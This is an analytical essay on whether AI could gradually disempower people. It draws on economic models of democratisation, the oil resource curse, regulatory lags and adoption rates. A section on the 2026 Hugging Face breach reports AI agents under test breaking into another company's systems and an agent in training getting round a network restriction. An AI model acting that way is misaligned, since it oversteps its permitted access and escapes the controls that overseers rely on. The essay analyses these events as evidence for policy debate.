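Soldiers and police can refuse a government's orders. If it mistreats them or the people they come from, they can also overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken both of these limits on a government, and better surveillance might let it stop protests before they grew. Human officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. If AI wrote and interpreted laws, they might become too complicated for people to use without AI's help. A citizen could then keep all her rights but be unable to tell when the government had violated one.

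Duvenaud thinks governments might restrict protest because it had become more effective. A state can tolerate people blocking roads when most of them have to be at work the next morning, but he expects that it could not tolerate this if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had no jobs and plenty of time. He also expects politicians of every party to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, because delivering it would make their country fall behind its rivals. In that case, voters could not change the policy by electing a different government.

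Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They argue that states and companies invest in people because it pays, and that spending on schools, salaries and public services will stop bringing a return once AI does the work more cheaply. They base this on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. Many of these countries are rentier states, which live on income from these resources and depend little on their citizens' work and taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people to run the government and the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries in case the oil runs out.

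They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue. By their figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They would see a rise in company taxes to similar shares of revenue elsewhere as a sign that the curse had begun. Governments already publish these figures, so the shift would be easier to see than the leaks of wealth and control inside companies.

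### When the rich give way

Two economists, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, tried to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Their answer is that the elites feared revolution. A later version of the model, which Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, sets out for students, reduces the condition for a revolt to two numbers:

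θ > μ

Here θ is the share of all income that goes to the rich, and μ is the share of the economy's productive capacity that a revolution would destroy. Without a revolution, the poor share 1 − θ of the original income. After one, they share all that survives, which is 1 − μ of the original income. They therefore gain if θ is larger than μ. If the rich take 60 per cent and a revolution would destroy 40 per cent, the poor would go from sharing 40 per cent of the original income to sharing 60 per cent.

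This explains why the rich make concessions, but not why they extend the vote instead of just handing out money. People can organise a revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a recession, and once the danger passes the rich have no reason to keep paying. The poor know this, and they value a vote more than a payment because it also lets them set taxes when there is no threat of revolt. In the model, the rich therefore extend the vote when the poor would gain from a revolt and would not believe any promise of future payments.

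They also have the option of force. Acemoglu adds a cost of repression, κ, the share of income that a crackdown destroys in the year it happens. When the rich cannot buy off a revolt, they prefer force to democracy if

κ < [τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ)] / [θ(1 − β(1 − q))]

In this expression, δ is the rich's share of the population, τ is the tax rate that poor voters would choose, and C(τ) is the share of national income that the tax would waste. The chance that a revolt threatens in any given year is q, and β is how much the rich value next year's income compared with this year's. The numerator divided by θ is the share of income that the rich would lose every year under democracy. The rest of the denominator accounts for how often they would need to use force instead.

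Suppose democracy would cost the rich 20 per cent of their income, a revolt threatens every other year on average, and the discount factor, β, is 0.95. The rich then do better by using force if it destroys less than 38 per cent of their income. If human soldiers might mutiny and a crackdown would close factories, the cost might be 50 per cent, and the rich would concede the vote. If automated police could put down a revolt at a cost of 10 per cent, the rich would use them and keep power. Strikes add to the cost of repression, κ, only while people do the work, so AI that replaced workers would lower κ even if the police stayed human.

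Surveillance could have a larger effect by making threats of revolt rarer. If the police stopped most revolts early and the rich faced a threat only once every twenty years, they would lose less by using force than by conceding, as long as the crackdown destroyed less than 205 per cent of a year's income. No crackdown can destroy more than 100 per cent, so the rich would never concede.

Automation would also make people more willing to revolt, because they would have less to lose. The model assumes that every revolution succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability p, and failure leaves the poor with nothing, a revolt pays when

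p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

With the earlier figures, people would need at least a 67 per cent chance of success for a revolt to be worth the risk. If the rich took 95 per cent of income, a chance of just over 8 per cent would be enough, though an automated army might push the odds below that. A government could also prevent revolt by paying people enough that they would not want to risk losing the income. That would be more pleasant for them but would give them no more control.

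People in today's democracies already have the vote, but they could lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson think elites take it away when they would lose less from a coup than from the taxes it would let them avoid. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, lost its democracy in 1930, and then regained and lost it twice more before 1983. They also expect democracy to be less secure where taxes do little economic damage, as in a country that lives on natural resources. Voters there can tax the rich more heavily, which gives the rich more reason to stop them. Taxes on AI profits might also do little damage, since they would not discourage anyone from working. A constitutional limit on taxes could reassure the rich, but it would also restrict what voters can do with their vote.

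Acemoglu writes that some of the historical evidence fits the model but that much work remains. He also mentions rival explanations, including that elites extended the vote because they wanted a better-educated workforce. That explanation would support Duvenaud's argument more directly than a theory of revolution does, since AI would remove the need for that workforce.

### What oil did to democracy

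If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, governments with oil revenue should listen less. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he describes the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer as robust.

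Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that a country might be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil industry. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data on 163 countries going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own oil income rose. They found that higher oil income went with slightly more democracy. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or other minerals, 8 fitted the resource curse, 19 showed the opposite pattern, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

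Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than half of the years in the data can't be used to test that effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often as those with it.

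Andersen and Ross also criticised the study of the 53 countries for having no comparison group. Most of these countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil did so faster. This criticism seems right. A drug trial that gave everyone the drug and counted how many recovered would have the same flaw.

The estimated effect was not large. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation in the data) lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. The larger fall would take an average country from about 46 to 41. The result therefore depends a good deal on the choice of date, although the nationalisations give an independent reason to expect a change around then. Menaldo still disagreed, arguing in his 2016 book *The Institutions Curse*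 that weak governments turn to oil because they struggle to raise money in other ways.

Andersen and Ross also cite studies that offer the sceptic more comfort. In these studies, oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. If AI income worked like oil income, today's democracies would probably survive it, while people in authoritarian countries would have less hope of ever getting a vote that counts.

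Their history of the oil industry also suggests that it matters who receives the profits from AI. When foreign companies kept the oil money, it did little to free governments from depending on their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies heavily, as Davidson recommends, would be more like the oil states after 1980.

### Norway, Oman and Qatar

Norway is the best-known oil state that remained a democracy. It has saved much of its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and has one of the highest standards of living in the world. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and had an honest civil service and a critical press before it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, has warned that other countries may find Norway's approach hard to copy. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a study in which most countries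 became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Today's democracies would enter an AI economy with their institutions already in place, as Norway's were when it found oil. Norway's democracy has survived a large oil income, but the state has never stopped needing its people. Drago and Laine estimate that about 70 per cent of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and much of that comes from taxes on work and spending. Norwegians also staff the ministries, the courts and the police, and the army conscripts both men and women. Norway's example therefore doesn't show that democracy would survive if the state needed nothing from its citizens.

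Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, infant mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced an armed rebellion in the south, so he had a strong reason to win people over. If automated police had protected him, he might have spent much less on clinics.

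Qatar is perhaps the closest example today of a state that needs little from its citizens. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. Citizens pay no income tax and get free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs, but have very little say over national policy. Qatar first held elections for its national council in 2021, and in 2024 more than 90 per cent of voters in a referendum approved changes that ended them. This looks a lot like relative disempowerment, and most Qataris seem content with it. The foreign workers are a problem for the dependence argument. Qatar could not function without them, but they have even less political power than its citizens, because being needed gives people influence only if they can safely stop work.

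### Pensioners, constitutions and soldiers

Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid of them. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with roughly half of those under 25, and Social Security and Medicare account for about a third of federal spending. In 2024 Britain's Labour government took winter heating payments away from about 10 million pensioners. The pensioners could not strike, but Labour did badly in the next local elections, and within a year the government had restored the payments to most of them.

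This is good evidence that a group doesn't need economic power to win at elections, but it applies only if elections stay fair. A government that wanted to ignore pensioners' votes would have to interfere with a system that also protects the nurses, engineers and police officers it needs. Pensioners are also protected because the young expect to grow old, a point raised in the online debate about property after AI. If nobody worked, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, but there would be no working majority to defend fair elections.

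The sceptic can also argue that laws and habits outlast the interests that produced them. Swiss men voted by about two to one in 1971 to let women vote in national elections, and hardly any of them can have feared that women would otherwise revolt. People may come to believe in equal rights, whatever their rulers' reasons for first granting them. Acemoglu and Robinson also treat formal rights as longer-lasting than the power to revolt, which is why the poor in their model want the vote. But they leave open how durable a constitution is once a powerful group wants to change it.

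The American South shows that a constitutional right can fail without anyone repealing it. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. Southern states then used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to exclude black voters. In Louisiana the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Most black Southerners did not regain an effective vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Landowners needed black workers for most of that time, so this case too counts against the idea that people's votes are safe as long as their work is needed.

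Acemoglu uses the South to illustrate another model, in which a small elite can buy influence through lobbying, bribery or private force. Giving citizens the vote increases their power, but the elite responds by spending more, because it has few members and each has a great deal to gain. In the simplest version, it gets its way exactly as often as before. The vote has some effect if something limits what money can buy under democracy. The local votes on data centres, where the industry reportedly outspent its opponents and still lost, suggest that such limits exist today. A sceptic who relies on constitutions in an AI economy has to assume that these limits will hold when the owners are much richer and voters can no longer gain leverage by withholding their work.

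Human officials and soldiers can still refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April and partly credited the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

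Soldiers with few ties to the public may be less reluctant to use force against protesters, and automated forces would have no such ties. In early 2011 more than 100,000 people protested in Bahrain, which had fewer than 600,000 citizens, but the protests failed. The government had recruited many of its police from Pakistan and other countries, and Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 troops to support it.

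Armies still need many people. Russia and Ukraine have used drones on an enormous scale and have still had to recruit hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The sceptic's argument holds for as long as this is true, and perhaps longer if legislatures decide what military AI may do. They could require it to refuse orders to act against parliament, or to wait for approval from several officials in different branches of government. An AI system that disobeyed a president under these rules would be working as intended. But governments usually want AI that obeys them, and Kulveit and his co-authors list reliable obedience among the reasons states will adopt it. Voters would have to demand such rules while the army depends on soldiers who can refuse orders.

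## How fast political and legal corrections act

Like rules for military AI, some other safeguards work only if they come in time. For example, an order to bring back human buyers would help the pump company only while somebody still knew how to buy castings.

Davidson would wait to address such problems until they emerge, because people will then understand them better and have capable AI to help. He adds that if everyone were about to lose all power, they would all have an enormous incentive to prevent it.

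David Collingridge described the main difficulty with this plan in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Davidson is right that waiting brings knowledge, but it also reduces people's power to act. The incentive he describes would be strongest when people were least able to act on it. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could still correct cheaply after discovering a mistake, rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the problem.

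### From first harm to changed behaviour

The correction lag has five stages. Someone has to detect the harm and then trace it to its cause (attribution). Enough people have to form a coalition behind a remedy, and a government or regulator has to enact it. The remedy takes effect when the people it binds change what they do.

Most of the delay in withdrawing thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, came from detecting the harm and tracing it to the drug. An employee of Grünenthal, the drug's German maker, took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956. Grünenthal began selling the drug in October 1957, and over the next few years doctors saw more and more babies with missing or shortened limbs. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, warned the company on 15 November 1961 that thalidomide was the likely cause. Grünenthal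 withdrew it within two weeks, after a newspaper had reported his suspicions. By the usual estimate, the drug harmed more than 10,000 children.

The United States then changed its drug law much faster than West Germany did. In October 1962, less than a year after Lenz's warning, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. It could work from a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had already been pushing, largely because he thought prices were too high. West Germany did not require comparable proof until 1978.

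AI might well have shortened the early stages, as Davidson would expect. A system that compared prescriptions with birth records could perhaps have found the link in 1958, because the injury was rare and unmistakable. But a system that searched the pump company's records for harm would find higher profits and satisfied customers. Somebody would first have to decide that losing the ability to buy castings was a harm, and then start measuring it.

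### A slow law and a fast order

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The arrival of ChatGPT led negotiators to add rules for general-purpose models, and they agreed on a text in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in some regulated products.

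That is six years and seven months from proposal to effect for most high-risk systems, and more than seven years for the rest. No disaster prompted the Act, so this count excludes the time for detection and attribution. Some parts took effect sooner, such as the bans on a few practices, which have applied since February 2025.

On 20 March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other people. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy almost immediately. It restored access on 28 April, 39 days after the leak, having added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data.

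The authority could act in ten days because it already had powers under the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, more than six years after the Commission proposed it in January 2012. The GDPR let it order OpenAI to protect people's data, but no comparable law would have let it object to companies handing too many decisions to AI systems.

### Five months after the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a failure, so it is not an example of control passing to AI systems that work as intended. It should have been easier for governments to respond to, because it had a victim, a date and computer logs.

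| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause after another incident | 76 |
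| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 80 |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation | 81 |
| 14 October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | 95 |
| 3 December | The companies agree on dates for carrying out the accord | 145 |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI then restricted itself before any government did, pausing the training that prepares its latest models for release and postponing its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. After an agent in a training run got round a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported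 on 28 September that it had shelved a release planned for October. These pauses were probably expensive, but no law required them, and OpenAI could decide when to end them.

The federal government had little capacity to detect the problem itself. Its centre for testing AI models has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Responsibility for the problem is also still in dispute. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports. If he is right, the obvious remedy is to punish companies for the instructions they give, though restricting the systems makes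 more sense if they did act on their own.

The accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November, nearly four months after the breach, it had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised that the government would set out later in the month which laws apply to AI laboratories (Bensinger, *Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, 2026).

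Michael also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February to decide how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed the accord, and they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even this voluntary remedy will therefore produce its first standards more than six months after the breach.

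Congress had passed no law on runaway agents by 4 December, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what such a law should contain. Legislators do have bills to work from, as Kefauver did. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three that would let the government block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let a regulator limit how fast AI developers increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, nearly two and a half years after the breach.

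### What Washington can do quickly

The president can act much faster than Congress. On 12 June 2026, a month before the breach, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them 18 days later (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Michael has said the government would probably impose such controls again on a company that did not cooperate. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no specific statute or published threshold limits this power. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's wider approach a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government had not published the framework behind it.

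This is the sceptic's best evidence that someone could stop a dangerous system in time. It is weaker evidence that someone would stop a structural transfer of control, because an official has to want to use the power. Trump regards AI as vital to American competitiveness, and he would see a company that makes pumps more cheaply than its foreign rivals as a success. Companies can also challenge such orders. In a separate dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic persuaded one court to block its designation as a security risk, though an appeals court upheld another designation.

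Congress can also act quickly when a remedy suits enough people. In September 2026 senators from both parties introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, one of the public's main complaints about AI. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes what appears to be the same bill becoming law in early December, about three months after its introduction. The law requires new data centres to pay for any extra demand they create or build their own power supply. But it also makes projects harder to challenge in court, and the White House expects it to lead to more data centres, so it may speed the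 spread of AI.

### How fast people hand over decisions

The time available for a correction depends on how fast people hand over decisions to AI, which is different from how fast AI improves. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, found that this task length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, such as one the UK AI Security Institute published in May, put the doubling time closer to four months.

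Adoption by firms is much slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents in 2026, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Both figures count companies rather than the decisions they delegate to AI. A firm where AI writes the advertisements and people still decide everything important counts as one user, and so does the pump company, however much it delegates.

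The fastest measured change was at Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An AI company is also an unusual workplace, since its staff build the tool, trust it more than most people would and can often check its work by running the code. Still, the figure suggests that a large share of the work can move to AI within months once a system is good enough and its users are keen.

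### How long the window stays open

These rates can be turned into deadlines using odds, here meaning the share of decisions AI makes divided by the share people make. When AI makes 20 per cent of decisions the odds are 0.25, and when it makes 80 per cent they are 4. Many technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt them, and odds that double at a steady rate produce this pattern.

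Suppose harm becomes visible when AI makes 20 per cent of decisions, and reversal becomes impractical at 80 per cent. The odds must then rise sixteenfold, which takes four doublings. If they double every year, people have four years to act. If they double every three years, people have twelve. In general,

window = D × log₂{[b / (1 − b)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)]}

where D is the time the odds take to double, a is the share at which harm shows, and b is the share at which reversal becomes impractical. The table applies the measured rates to the same two thresholds.

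| Measured change | Time for the odds to double | Window from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by Claude at Anthropic | Just over a month | Under 5 months |
| Large companies scaling up agents | 14 months | 4.7 years |
| American firms using AI | 22 months | 7.4 years |

A correction like Italy's would fit into any of these windows. A law that took as long as the AI Act would fit only the longest, with about nine months to spare. If lawmakers began work on such a law when AI made 20 per cent of decisions, and the odds doubled every year, AI would be making 96 per cent by the time the law applied. If the odds doubled every three years, the figure would be 54 per cent, and people could still change course. So Davidson's plan to wait is reasonable if companies hand over decisions as slowly as they have adopted most technologies, but not if the rest of the economy hands them over as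 quickly as Anthropic has.

Nobody has measured either threshold, and the one for noticing may be too optimistic. If people notice nothing until AI makes half of all decisions, only two doublings remain, and the windows shrink from four and twelve years to two and six. If they notice at 10 per cent, they gain a little more than one doubling. Keeping reversal practical until AI made 90 per cent of decisions would add the same amount.

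A national average could also hide industries that have already passed the point of no return. If AI made 80 per cent of the decisions in a quarter of industries and none elsewhere, its share of all decisions would be only 20 per cent. The first harm might then appear just as AI's role became impractical to reverse in a quarter of the economy. Regulators would need to know the share of decisions AI makes in each industry, rather than the share of companies that use it.

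### What makes reversal impractical

Soon after closing its purchasing department, the pump company could still phone its former buyers. Ten years later, many would have retired, and the people training new buyers might never have done the job. The American nuclear weapons programme had this problem in the 2000s, when it needed more of a classified warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Government auditors reported in 2009 that this had delayed work on the warheads by at least a year. The programme did relearn the process, but it had far more money and time than a pump company would have.

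AI could make lost skills easier to recover. An AI tutor with records of every order might train new buyers in months rather than the two years the directors expect. The company would then rely on the system to teach people to work without it, which is fine as long as the system works as intended. But the new buyers would still lack experience of the occasional bad year when a supplier fails.

Even where skills are missing, a government could lower switching costs by stopping every pump maker's system at once, so that none lost sales to a domestic rival. But people may evade such a ban, as Italy's order against ChatGPT suggests. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while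 Italians made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks. ChatGPT was then four months old. After ten years of use, people would have a stronger reason to evade a ban, and those who obeyed it would find it harder to go back to working without AI.

Dependence is harder to undo because one company cannot do it alone. Suppose the foundries also use AI, and their systems change prices every few seconds and accept orders only from other software. Even if the pump company rehired all twelve buyers and they still had their skills, they would have nobody to call. Competition between AI suppliers would not solve this. It helps a customer replace one supplier with another, which is much easier than returning the work to people. For example, Harris and Cho report that Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that by May the Pentagon had agreed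 to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

The Dutch abandoned voting machines after nearly every municipality had adopted them, a share well above the 80 per cent in the example. In October 2006 campaigners showed on television how to tamper with the machines. By May 2008 the government had decided to return to paper ballots and red pencils, which Dutch voters have used since. Going back was practical because almost anyone can learn to count paper ballots, elections are far enough apart to allow preparation, and no municipality loses business to another by counting slowly. Few of the pump company's decisions meet all three conditions.

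A government could test how easily an industry could stop relying on AI before any harm occurs. It could require every pump maker to run without AI in purchasing for the same week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators, and to report which orders it failed to place. The companies would lose some sales that week, especially to foreign rivals. But the pump company would start failing the test soon after the employees who did its purchasing left, while they were still young enough to come back.

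## Whether the safeguards back one another up or fail together

If a law required one week a year without AI, a government worried about exports might soon repeal it. The sceptic can accept that, because no single safeguard has to be enough. Ownership, liability, oversight rules and the vote could each fail quite often and together still protect people well, as long as they seldom fail at the same time.

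Suppose each of the four safeguards fails 30 per cent of the time, and any one that holds is enough to keep people in charge. If the failures are independent, all four fail in about 0.8 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose a single cause disables all four in 20 per cent of cases. To keep its overall failure rate at 30 per cent, each safeguard must fail independently in 12.5 per cent of the remaining cases. All four then fail in about 20 per cent of cases, roughly 25 times as often as before, although each safeguard is as reliable as it was.

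| Chance that a shared cause disables every safeguard | All of four fail | All of eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Adding safeguards helps a great deal if they are independent, but hardly at all if a shared cause can disable them. The calculation also favours the sceptic by assuming that one working safeguard is enough. Liability alone would compensate an injured worker without putting anybody in charge of the pump company. If at least two safeguards had to hold, four independent ones would fail to protect people 8.4 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for the real safeguards, but there are arguments about whether a shared cause exists.

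### How repairing one institution can weaken another

People usually expect institutions to correct each other, as when governments regulate companies and voters replace governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that the influence can run in either direction, because the connection between two institutions doesn't inherently favour people. It cites the tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking.

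What happened later to the tobacco companies supports the sceptic. From 1994 American states sued them, largely to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022. But smoking was costing the states money, which gave them their own reason to sue. A state that collects more tax from the pump company since the company adopted AI has no such reason to object to the system.

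Using one institution to protect people from another can also make them more dependent on the first. The twelve buyers used to pay $300,000 a year in tax. If the government now taxes AI profits and gives each of them $50,000 a year, it spends $600,000 a year on them. They can live on the money, but they have lost their economic influence over the state, and the state has gained economic influence over them. Their income now depends on their vote, so two safeguards that could once have failed separately would probably fail together.

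Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, shows how this dependence works. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, because of a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. His successor won office promising full dividends, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would have given. Voters could punish politicians for the cut but could not reliably reverse it. Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on each year's budget, though they would still need the state to enforce their ownership.

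Kulveit and his co-authors see the same problem in culture. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state gains power over what they can read and say. If they instead give voters more direct power over the state, content that manipulates voters has more influence on the state. This shows that the safeguards depend on one another, but not that they will fail. Relying more on the vote is sensible as long as the vote is secure.

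The argument about incentives comes closest to identifying a shared cause of failure. Companies that build AI want lighter regulation because it increases their profits, states support AI research for economic and military advantage, and some people want less stigma attached to relationships with AI. They don't have to conspire. Competition is the most likely reason all the safeguards would weaken together. Owners who insist on understanding every decision may lose business to owners who don't. A country with strict liability and oversight rules may lose companies to its neighbours, and its voters may then elect a government that promises to relax those rules.

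The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful about competition. He doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude against people, and considers "checks and balances forever" much more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion, because companies and governments that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that kept people involved.

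A formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) partly supports both men. If AI systems compete to work with people, and a system without their help is 70 per cent as productive as one with it, competition can raise the human share of output to as much as 30 per cent. That share falls to zero as AI stops depending on human help, however many systems are competing.

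### What human control costs a company

Competition can disable the safeguards only if keeping people in charge is expensive. The small purchasing team that would let the pump company switch off its system costs $2 million a year, or a twentieth of its profit. A rival of the same size with no such team might grow by 10 per cent a year. If both companies reinvest all their profit, the pump company would then grow by 9.5 per cent and take about 150 years to fall to half its rival's size, a lead the rival could lose in one bad year.

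But if the industry were growing by 30 per cent a year and the pump company halved its own growth by waiting for people to make decisions, it would fall to half its rival's size in under six years. Wages are therefore a minor part of the cost of keeping people. A company is much more likely to lose its market because its people are slower than the machine or make worse decisions.

The best evidence on the quality of decisions is a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. *Humanwashing* (2026) reports that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were and raised it where the AI was not. If this pattern holds, human control will reduce performance more as AI improves, possibly in many industries at once. However, the studies date from 2020 to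 2023 and did not measure the value of people being able to take over when the AI fails.

Speed is a growing problem too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents produce plans and actions faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that long use of automation wears down the skills reviewers need. They recommend deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and work that maintains their skills. These measures take time, so a company under pressure would be tempted to drop them. When a simulation in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) raised the fixed cost of human control by two-thirds, people spent less time in control and incidents rose by about 23 per cent.

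A company can save money by using people only where they matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people approve each decision above a certain value, watch for exceptions among the rest, and review the system's overall results. The pump company had a similar arrangement, in which its buyers checked only the large orders, and soon afterwards it employed no buyers. Almost all the experts interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as normal today, and many expected people to move from approving decisions to monitoring them.

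The company could lose the option of using human buyers even before AI is good enough to replace them. If students expect AI to do most purchasing in ten years, few will train as buyers, and companies will see little point in training them. Kulveit and his co-authors call this anticipatory disinvestment. The shortage makes human buyers more expensive, which gives companies another reason to adopt AI.

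### Rules that bind every competitor

The sceptic can reasonably reply that a law can impose the same cost on every company. If every pump maker had to keep a purchasing team like the one above, a company with $400 million in sales would need to raise its prices by only half a per cent to pay for it.

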